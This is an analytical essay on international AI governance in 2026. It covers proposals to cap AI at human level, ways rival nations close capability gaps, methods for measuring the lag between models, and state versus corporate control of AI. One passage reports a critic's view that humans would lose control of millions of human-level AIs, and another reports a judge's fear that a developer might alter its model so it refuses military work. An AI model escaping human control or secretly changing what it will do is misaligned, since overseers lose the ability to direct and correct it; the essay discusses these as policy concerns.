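Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, doubts that a government would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, a country holds back because an attack would bring retaliation. If the same reasoning applied here, China would leave American data centres alone even after America cheated, because destroying them would mean losing its own. The loss would be huge, because both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

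China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation. Each country keeps a reserve of chips that the threat doesn't cover, in the proportions that existed before the deal. Davidson puts the 2040 shares of world compute at 35% for the United States and 20% for China. After mutual destruction they would be 80% and 8%, so China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

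Governments would also struggle to know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of a forbidden AI project might be training records that experts interpret differently. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but one false alarm could wreck much of the world economy.

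### Lower ceilings

Other proposals would stop AI earlier. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed fixed limits on computation in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would allow no more than 10^27 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations a second to run one. Aguirre wants to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, while allowing powerful tools that lack at least one of these qualities. His limits are much simpler to check than Plan A's moving ceiling, because an inspector can count operations without judging how capable a model is.

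The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules. It would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would probably ban human-level AI too. Its sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*) defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An Associated Press report (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*) mentions only systems that exceed human ability. A law limited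 to those systems might permit a world of human-level AI.

The Act had not become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends in early January 2027.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international halt in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could still use today's safe applications.

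| Proposal | What it limits | Where AI would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Mainly algorithms and training, while compute grows | Top human experts, from the mid-2030s to about 2040 |
| Aguirre | Operations used to train or run a model | Short of AI that is autonomous, general and highly intelligent at once |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems defined by their abilities | Below human level across a broad range of tasks |
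| Scher and colleagues | Scale of training, and dangerous research | Near the level reached when the halt begins |

Of these, only Plan A is designed to bring AI to human level and hold it there. The others would hold AI at that level only if governments adopted them late or set the limit too high.

### Drawing the line

No test gives a single number for "human level", and AI already far exceeds people at some tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids comparing AI with people by defining superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't safely test for that ability, so the draft also relies on limits they can check. The draft's definition would permit systems well above human level that lack this ability, whereas the Act's might cover an ordinary AI office assistant.

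Limits on training compute are easier to apply, but training compute only loosely indicates what a model can do. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by giving it more computation for each problem. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that this could undermine rules based on training compute. Aguirre's second limit addresses part of the problem, though it wouldn't stop somebody from dividing the work among many copies of a model.

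Plan A has governments negotiate the capability ceiling and tries to monitor all AI activity near it. This is demanding because the ceiling is close to the level at which AI becomes dangerous. In the scenario's default path, which has no deal, AI takes only two months to go from top-expert level to superintelligence. Errors that would hardly matter under a lower ceiling could therefore be fatal.

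Some readers don't think a ceiling on each AI's ability would hold. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mitchell Porter argues that people would lose control of millions of very intelligent AIs whatever the rules. The scenario's team replies by asking who would build the superintelligence, given that AI research on legal chips would be public and closely regulated. That is a good answer to the worry that somebody would build a better model in secret, but a weaker one to Porter's worry that the human-level AIs would already be uncontrollable.

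### Secret projects and better algorithms

The 1.5% of chips that inspectors can't find could all belong to one secret project. Alexander reports that the group calculated such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's article, a team member estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. The team estimates a roughly 10% chance that such a project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040.

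This estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a project with a thirtieth of the compute could train a model as good as the pre-deal frontier after about three years. Plan A has to slow algorithmic progress a great deal for secret projects to take a decade.

Its openness makes that harder. The authors very roughly guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% if auditors filtered what left the research sites, and 14% if researchers lived inside and couldn't communicate with anyone outside. They still prefer full transparency because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects, and because companies would have less reason to look for algorithms they couldn't keep to themselves. The published research would also show everyone which methods the governments had decided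 to ban.

A fixed compute cap has the same weakness. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, in five years Aguirre's training limit would allow AI that would now take about 240 times the permitted computation to train. To keep AI ability constant, governments would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year. A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress, but no one has tested this. A discovery that let powerful AI run on modest hardware would be a bigger problem, because inspectors would have to look for small groups of chips all over the world. The team thinks such a discovery is unlikely, since people have sought brain-like designs for a long time without success.

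### Who decides, and who stays outside

*Total research transparency would be nice* describes openness as the main way of deciding on rules in Plan A, but openness can only show governments what they disagree about. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other by phone, and China eventually gives way.

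*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign treaties partly to avoid settling disputes like this. A government would be reluctant to put its economy within a rival's reach without knowing what would happen in a disagreement short of mutual destruction. One of the authors replied that open research plus the threat would still be better than today's arrangements, but conceded a real gap by inviting critics to propose a better procedure. Any voting rule would have to specify who breaks a tie between Washington and Beijing, and neither is likely to give that power to anyone else.

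China might not want the deal. The same essay puts America's lead in AI models at about eight months and lists many industries where China is ahead, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A government that expected to catch up would have little reason to accept foreign inspectors. The author replied that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to sign, so if China caught up, America would become keener. The best time for an agreement may therefore be while each side thinks it could lose.

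Other states join in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander says that their agreement isn't strictly necessary, because none could do much with AI on their own. This may be true in 2029, but Plan A then helps dozens of companies around the world catch up. Davidson notes that once Europe had frontier AI, it would have to put its data centres somewhere too. If some were within America's reach and others within China's, America would then need China's help to stop a European violation, and China and Europe could cheat together.

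### When the deal ends

The scenario's team thinks there is about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040. Combined with the 5–20% chance of getting something like it, this implies about a 2.5–10% chance that such a regime begins and lasts until 2040. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A is adopted, and says every alternative is worse.

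Davidson mainly objects that a deal that collapsed would be more dangerous than no deal at all. World compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More countries and companies could also start one.

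Davidson would do the reverse of Plan A by halting construction of chip factories and data centres and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If this went badly, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips that their economies had come to depend on. However, algorithms leak more easily than hardware, and the new methods might produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up from the scenario's team, accepts that a version based mainly on limiting compute would address Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce.

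A full halt, which the authors call "Plan S", would avoid most of the work of judging new models. But based on the record of arms control, they expect even a well-run halt to collapse into another race within a decade or so. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. The authors would prefer a halt if they thought the deal would be stable and that better AI would do little for safety research.

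This evidence also counts against Plan A, which needs a more intrusive treaty to last more than ten years. The chip capacity that remains when a halt ends matters as much as how long the halt lasts. Plan S as written lets chip factories keep expanding slowly, and a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* argues that this would make the eventual restart much faster. Reducing the number of chips and banning research on more efficient ones would give governments more time to renegotiate if the treaty collapsed. That seems right, and it makes a halt with shrinking chip capacity a stronger alternative to Plan A than the version *AI 2040 Plan A* rejects.

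### Signs that a regime is holding or failing

Talks alone are weak evidence that governments will agree. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. A joint register of chips would be much stronger evidence, as would a trial in which American and Chinese inspectors each monitored a working data centre in the other's country. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, so binding American limits on research compute would be another early sign of agreement.

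Once a deal was in force, the most useful figure to track would be the gap between the number of chips manufactured and the number inspectors could find. If that gap grew from the assumed 1.5% to 5%, a secret project could have more than three times as much compute. It would also be a bad sign if a country moved its data centres home, put air defences around them, or disabled the mechanism that let its rival switch off its chips, or if leading researchers dropped out of public work.

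The first serious test of the agreement would come when a company found something valuable that the rules forbade. If its government visibly gave up benefits to enforce the ban, and a new leader later renewed the commitment, there would be good reason to expect the agreement to last. Several uneventful years would be weaker evidence, because AI might have stopped improving for technical reasons, leaving nobody with anything to gain by cheating. Inspectors could test for this by checking whether companies were still finding methods that would take AI above the ceiling if governments allowed their use.

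## How followers get comparable systems and how to measure the gap

A plateau would produce evenly matched rivals only if followers could get systems like the leader's. A follower can train its own model, run one that another developer has published, train on a stronger model's answers, steal that model or its methods, or pay to use it. Many followers combine these approaches. Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, trains on rented American chips. CTV News reports that US officials accuse it of also training on the answers of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

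| Route | What it needs | What the follower gets | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | Chips, data, researchers and months of work | A model it controls fully | Export controls on chips |
| Open-weight model | Chips to run it | A copy nobody can take back, usually some months behind the best | Developers keeping later models closed |
| Distillation | Access to a stronger model, plus training of its own | Much of the stronger model's ability for less compute | Account bans, detection, closed release |
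| Theft | Hackers, spies or an insider | The leader's own model or methods | Security |
| Buying access | Money and permission | Use of the best model on sale, without a copy | The seller or its government |

### Training a model independently

GLM-5, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), gives a rough idea of what this takes. It has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. It was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, which cites a Reuters report that Z.ai used only Huawei chips. Companies outside the AI industry can develop such models too. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) points out that the food-delivery firm Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 without any Nvidia hardware, and that the model soon reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace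 for AI models.

So American export controls don't prevent Chinese firms from training good models, but they do make it hard to keep up, because the leaders have far more compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts China 6 to 18 months behind the US and blames a shortage of compute, not of talent (Li, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, 2026).

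Followers can try to make up for having less compute with better methods, but Epoch AI doubts that they can out-invent the leaders for long. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, so a company with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions also save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. One example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

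Copying the leaders' methods is easier. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers released similar models within months of OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. But even after a follower understands a new method, its own training run might take three months, and the leaders keep working in the meantime. The leaders can also read whatever the followers publish.

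Until recently, Chinese firms could get around the chip controls by renting American chips in third countries. Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German article that cites The Information. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required anyone supplying American chips to a foreign data centre to get a licence if the centre provides Chinese firms with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s.

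That threshold is low. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 750 of them would need about five months to do the 4 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. A firm that stayed under the threshold could still run experiments and train smaller models, but one such cluster would be far too small to train a frontier model.

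Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). If Moonshot lost all its foreign compute, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would arrive around mid-2027. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, adds that the company is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. But its next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed a November target, and the rule could delay it into 2027.

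These dates come from unnamed insiders, and it is too early to tell how much the rule will slow anyone. Shortages also push developers to find more efficient designs. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times as large (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If independent tests confirm this, the rule will have gained the United States less time than the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests.

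### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run it. A government or firm that has never trained a model can run an open-weight one, adapt it, and keep its requests private, and the developer can't switch the model off.

The chips are still expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Users also can't learn how to build a successor from the published files. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

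This route depends on at least one strong developer continuing to publish its models, and companies often change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta seemed to be backing away from them, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba was also leaning towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, opened its models after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded.

Developers may also withhold weights for safety reasons. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk that people would use it for cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The safety concern would be stronger for a model as good as the best human hackers or biologists, so today's lag between open and closed models may be a poor guide to the lag at human level. A developer could also publish the weights of its models up to that level and then stop.

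Governments could also restrict open models, though the US government hasn't moved to do so. In July 2026 it defended open-weight development while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can work with little data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models.

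Small distilled models like these can learn a narrow skill from a larger model, but they lack much of its broader knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a test of competition mathematics and 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% in mathematics and 62.1% in science, while one with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics and 33.8% in science.

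Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. Followers still have to do a lot of their own training by trial and error, because a model seems to need this to reason well in many different settings. Distillation therefore supplements independent training, and a developer without substantial compute can't get very far with it.

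Anthropic has published the most figures on how much distillation goes on. It attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese firms, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank SCSP. Alibaba's Qwen team accounted for over 28.8 million of them, and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. The firms allegedly used some 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Many requests pass through "transfer stations", relays that hide who is asking. In September Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million more suspicious exchanges, according to The News International.

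These are one side's allegations, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student models improved. SCSP concedes that benchmark results can't show how much of the gains came from distillation and how much from the Chinese firms' own engineering. China's commerce ministry has replied that many American companies distil Chinese models too, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

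There is better evidence that blocking distillation hurts followers. Constantin reports that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic improved their defences, and that a person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed its work. A follower needs only one good model to distil, so a firm's defences protect its lead much better if every other developer near the frontier adopts them too. This is harder to arrange when there are more firms at the frontier.

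### Theft and bought access

Stealing a model's weights would give a follower the leader's system almost at once. A model of Kimi K3's size, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about six hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. This is why Plan A would severely limit the data leaving its research sites. The thief would still need chips to run the model and wouldn't automatically know how to build the next one.

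Stolen methods take compute and time to use, but they improve every model the follower trains afterwards. They are also harder to guard, because researchers remember them when they change jobs. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists espionage, returning researchers, smuggled chips and distillation among the ways Chinese developers benefit from American work. It gives distillation priority because distillation plausibly matters a lot and is relatively fixable. Nobody can say with much confidence how much theft contributes, since successful thieves have good reason to hide it.

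Buying access is the fastest legal route to a comparable system, but also the least secure. Any customer the seller accepts can use its best commercial model on the day of release. In June 2026, however, Washington abruptly ordered the suspension of top American models overseas (Chang, *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*). Chen and Soni report for Reuters that Washington later lifted its curbs on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, but that the curbs had helped drive demand for the Chinese open-source model GLM-5.2.

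A state that rents its AI from a foreign company has comparable AI only while the company and the company's government allow it, so the state is closer to a customer than a rival. An open-weight model that the state runs on its own chips counts more toward a multipolar outcome, even if the model is several months older.

### Why a plateau helps followers

While the frontier is moving, a follower can improve quickly and still never catch up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present ability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability.

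In July 2026, the trend lines on the Epoch Capabilities Index put Chinese models at the level American models had reached about 6 months earlier. The gap was longer when measured by how long Chinese models would take to match an existing American model. On the same trend, they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, around March 2027, 11 months after its launch. China would have caught up by then if American progress had stopped at Mythos Preview, but would never catch up if both trends continued.

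tilmanr and Schaeffer raise the same issue for a deliberate slowdown. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed, and they divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The distinction matters at a plateau as well. A follower that relied on distillation could get close to a leader that had stopped improving, but only if the leader kept selling access. If the leader withdrew its best models, the follower would have to cover the remaining distance with its own chips and researchers.

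As a rough estimate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could train a model that matches the leader's current one in about 2.1 years if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If compute per dollar also kept growing 1.5-fold a year, the wait would fall to about 1.5 years, with no increase in spending.

This estimate could be wrong, depending on what caused the plateau. If the leader had stopped because nobody could find better algorithms, the follower couldn't count on them either and might have to pay for ten times the compute. That could take a rich country a few years, and a poor one might not be able to do it at all. If a treaty had imposed the plateau, its terms would determine how fast followers could advance. Any kind of plateau would make theft more attractive, because a stolen model that would now be outdated within a year would stay near the frontier until the plateau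 ended.

### Measuring lag in days

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag at release. He counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached at least the open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. He takes the scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because the same firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version.

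Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, so its lag at release was 64 days. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, though neither model had changed. The calculation is:

lag today = today's date − date when the leader first reached the follower's score

Between a follower's releases, only today's date changes, so the lag grows by one day every day. It drops when the follower releases a better model. New models from the leader don't affect it, so Kimi's lag would have reached 93 days even if Anthropic had released nothing since Fable 5.1.

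Release schedules can therefore make a large difference to the measured lag. Suppose Moonshot published its next improvement six months after K3.1 Pro and nobody else overtook it in the meantime. The lag would grow from 64 days at K3.1 Pro's release to about eight months just before the next release. With a year between releases, it would reach about 14 months. Measurements at the start and end of the cycle would both be correct despite this difference, so it is best to give the lag at release together with the usual interval between releases. With a six-month interval, the average lag over the cycle would be about five months.

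Other open-weight models had lags at release of 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1), 95 days (Kimi K3) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo). These lags show no clear trend. They are probably slightly too low, because the first proprietary model to match a follower's score usually exceeds it, so its developer may have reached the follower's level earlier, between two releases. scaling01 therefore gives a range, measuring the lag from both the nearest leading model scoring above the follower and the nearest one below.

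Raschka's method would stop working if the leader stopped improving. If a leader reached human level in January 2030 and then plateaued, and a follower matched it in January 2031, the formula would give a lag of five years in January 2035, even though the two systems were equally able. An assessor would then need to measure the difference in ability directly. The useful lag in days would be the one on the day the follower caught up.

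### Why published gaps disagree

Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, whatever country they come from. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla fitted a trend to data from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete. Epoch AI estimates a gap of about four months. Both estimates are higher than Kimi's 64 days, as expected, because a trend averages over good and bad moments in the release cycle. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, but bias is less of a worry here because Epoch AI's estimate is similar.

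The nine-month lag reported in the news in November 2026 was a forecast. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". The figure probably comes from an internal estimate that DeepSeek researchers made in October, which The News International describes. They thought their company was then roughly three to six months behind, and that the lag could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. The nine months therefore applies to one company, under a condition that hasn't been met.

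Some recent forecasts have overestimated this gap. According to Fortune (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at least six months earlier than many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected.

The gap of about 3% in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service. It is a difference in scores, so it can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The article mentions rankings from the benchmark LiveBench, which may be the basis of the figures. China Daily also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. The two organisations were probably using different tests, since the true gap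 is unlikely to have tripled between March and May and then shrunk again by the autumn.

Percentages also depend on how hard the test is. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows why in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It assumes that the chance of a model solving a task depends only on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

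CAISI then rescales ability so that each extra 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. The same gap can produce a large or small difference in success rates, depending on the tasks chosen. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. On an easy task that DeepSeek V4 solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time, a difference of less than 5 points.

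CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose made it look about two months behind. DeepSeek V4 did well on familiar public tests, scoring 90% on graduate-level science against GPT-5.5's 96%. On a programming test that CAISI built but never published, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI is a US agency with an interest in the outcome, but its estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because it chose its tests before it saw the results, and developers can't easily tune a model to tests they have never seen.

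Several people measured how far behind Kimi K3 was. scaling01 put the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives most of its weight to agents and short coding problems. On the Epoch index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each test, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Raschka's figure of 95 days (about three months) falls in between, though he counts from the publication of the weights and scaling01 counts from the announcement. Much of the public disagreement about the gap therefore comes from the choice of index and would remain even if everyone looked at the same model.

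The gap also widens and narrows over time. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart, the American lead was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and 9 points that November. A later comparison put Claude Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by five points. Extending the trend from 2023 to January 2025 would have put China ahead within months.

In late 2026, the best published Chinese models were probably two to eight months behind the best American models on sale. The lower estimates come from release-day comparisons and everyday tasks, and the higher ones from difficult, unfamiliar tests.

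### The spread among American developers

Comparisons between countries hide large differences within them. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Ergo was 45 points behind Fable 5.2, further than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 31 points behind.

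Amazon is among the world's richest companies and faces no export controls on chips. That it is still behind the frontier suggests that money and access to hardware aren't enough to reach it, although Ergo may not be the best model Amazon could build. Gul describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and contrasts it with China, where dozens of companies produce competitive models. If he is right, a setback at one or two Chinese firms would be unlikely to remove China from the competition.

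The number of separate developers near the top matters as much to the multipolar scenario as the gap between the two countries. Three American firms within a few weeks of one another would be three holders of comparable AI, unless their government took control of all of them.

### What the figures leave out

Every estimate here uses models that outsiders can test, but the leaders may have had better ones for months. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, although it isn't certain that this was the same version the company later described. Claude Fable 5, which had about the same estimated ability, went on sale 105 days later. If the February version was already that good, Amazon's Ergo was about nine months behind what Anthropic had internally and six months behind what it sold. Followers can have unreleased models too, but the difference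 between internal and released models matters most for the leader, which can use its best model to speed up its own research.

Developers also choose tests that flatter their models. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. But 24 of the 35 covered vision or work as an agent, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or very long documents. In early results on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old American model.

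A benchmark score doesn't measure what it cost to achieve. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 points on the Intelligence Index, but GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and Kimi K3 $0.84. List prices are a poor substitute for measuring the cost per task. DeepSeek V4 cost more than twice as much per token of ordinary input as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, yet CAISI found it cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Human-level AI that cost more than a human would have few uses, so two countries whose systems had equal scores but very different costs wouldn't have comparable systems in practice.

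A follower also needs enough chips to run its model for everyone who wants it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. By July 20, the company had stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had strained its computing power, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026).

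## Which powers states and corporations would each hold

A company can own one of the world's best AI models and still need permission to sell it abroad from its government, which may have an army and courts but be unable to build such a model itself. Control of human-level AI would depend on who could stop each system from running and who could make it do work that its owner refused to allow.

### Who controls what

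Private companies build the best systems largely because they pay for most of the work. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion the US government put into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with the more than $109 billion American private investors put into AI in 2024. The comparison is loose, because it leaves out military research and investment covers much more than research, but the gap is very large. Segal also quotes OpenAI researchers who think companies may now spend more on developing advanced AI than nearly any country spends on military research and development.

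Governments have more control over the physical inputs. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China had 15%, according to Segal. The EU hosted about 5%, according to Negele and colleagues. These shares are a year and a half old. They indicate which government could send inspectors or police to the machines, though a foreign company may own them.

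| Input or use | United States | China | A large AI firm | A middle power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Restricts exports, but needs allies' help | Makes its own, but is short of the best | Buys or designs them, within export rules | May control one stage, such as Dutch chipmaking machines |
| Data centres | About 75% of world compute | About 15% | Owns or rents them | Few; about 5% for the whole EU |
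| Electricity and land | Permits and grid rules | Permits, grid and plentiful power | Pays for power, needs permits | Permits; power is expensive in Europe |
| Models | Can press firms to delay or limit release | Firms own them, and the Party sets the direction | Owns the parameters and decides the design | Rents them or runs open-weight copies |
| Military use | Chooses suppliers and can exclude them | Steers firms' work towards the armed forces | Can refuse some uses, at a price | Buys abroad or funds its own defence firms |
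| Civilian use | Laws and courts | Laws and Party direction | Prices and terms of service | Laws and access to its market |
| Sales abroad | Can block them | Can restrict them, but many models are already public | Chooses customers if its government allows | Can look for another seller |

The American government has only limited control over chips. Pavel and colleagues point out that the supply chain runs through several allied countries, so export controls on China need the cooperation of governments such as Japan's and South Korea's.

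Chinese firms have less room to resist their government than American firms do. Segal writes that the interests of Chinese firms and the state don't always coincide, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command and directs private effort towards its own goals. He thinks the stability of this relationship gives China an advantage. In the United States the relationship is not settled, and the government and AI companies fought over it in public in 2026.

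### Procurement

The main dispute was over a contract with the Pentagon, which Anthropic signed in July 2025 for $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut its products out of defence work. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time.

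The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with it, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' defence work, but contractors can still use it for everything else.

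Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

So far neither side has got what it wanted. Anthropic has kept its restrictions but says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon has punished a supplier and lost the use of some of the best models available.

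The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the result. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). An AI company that still updates its models can change what they will do, whereas a maker of artillery shells can refuse the next order but can't change the shells already in the depot. The more military work AI does, the more this should worry a government, and the more it will want models under its own control.

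### Licences and export rules

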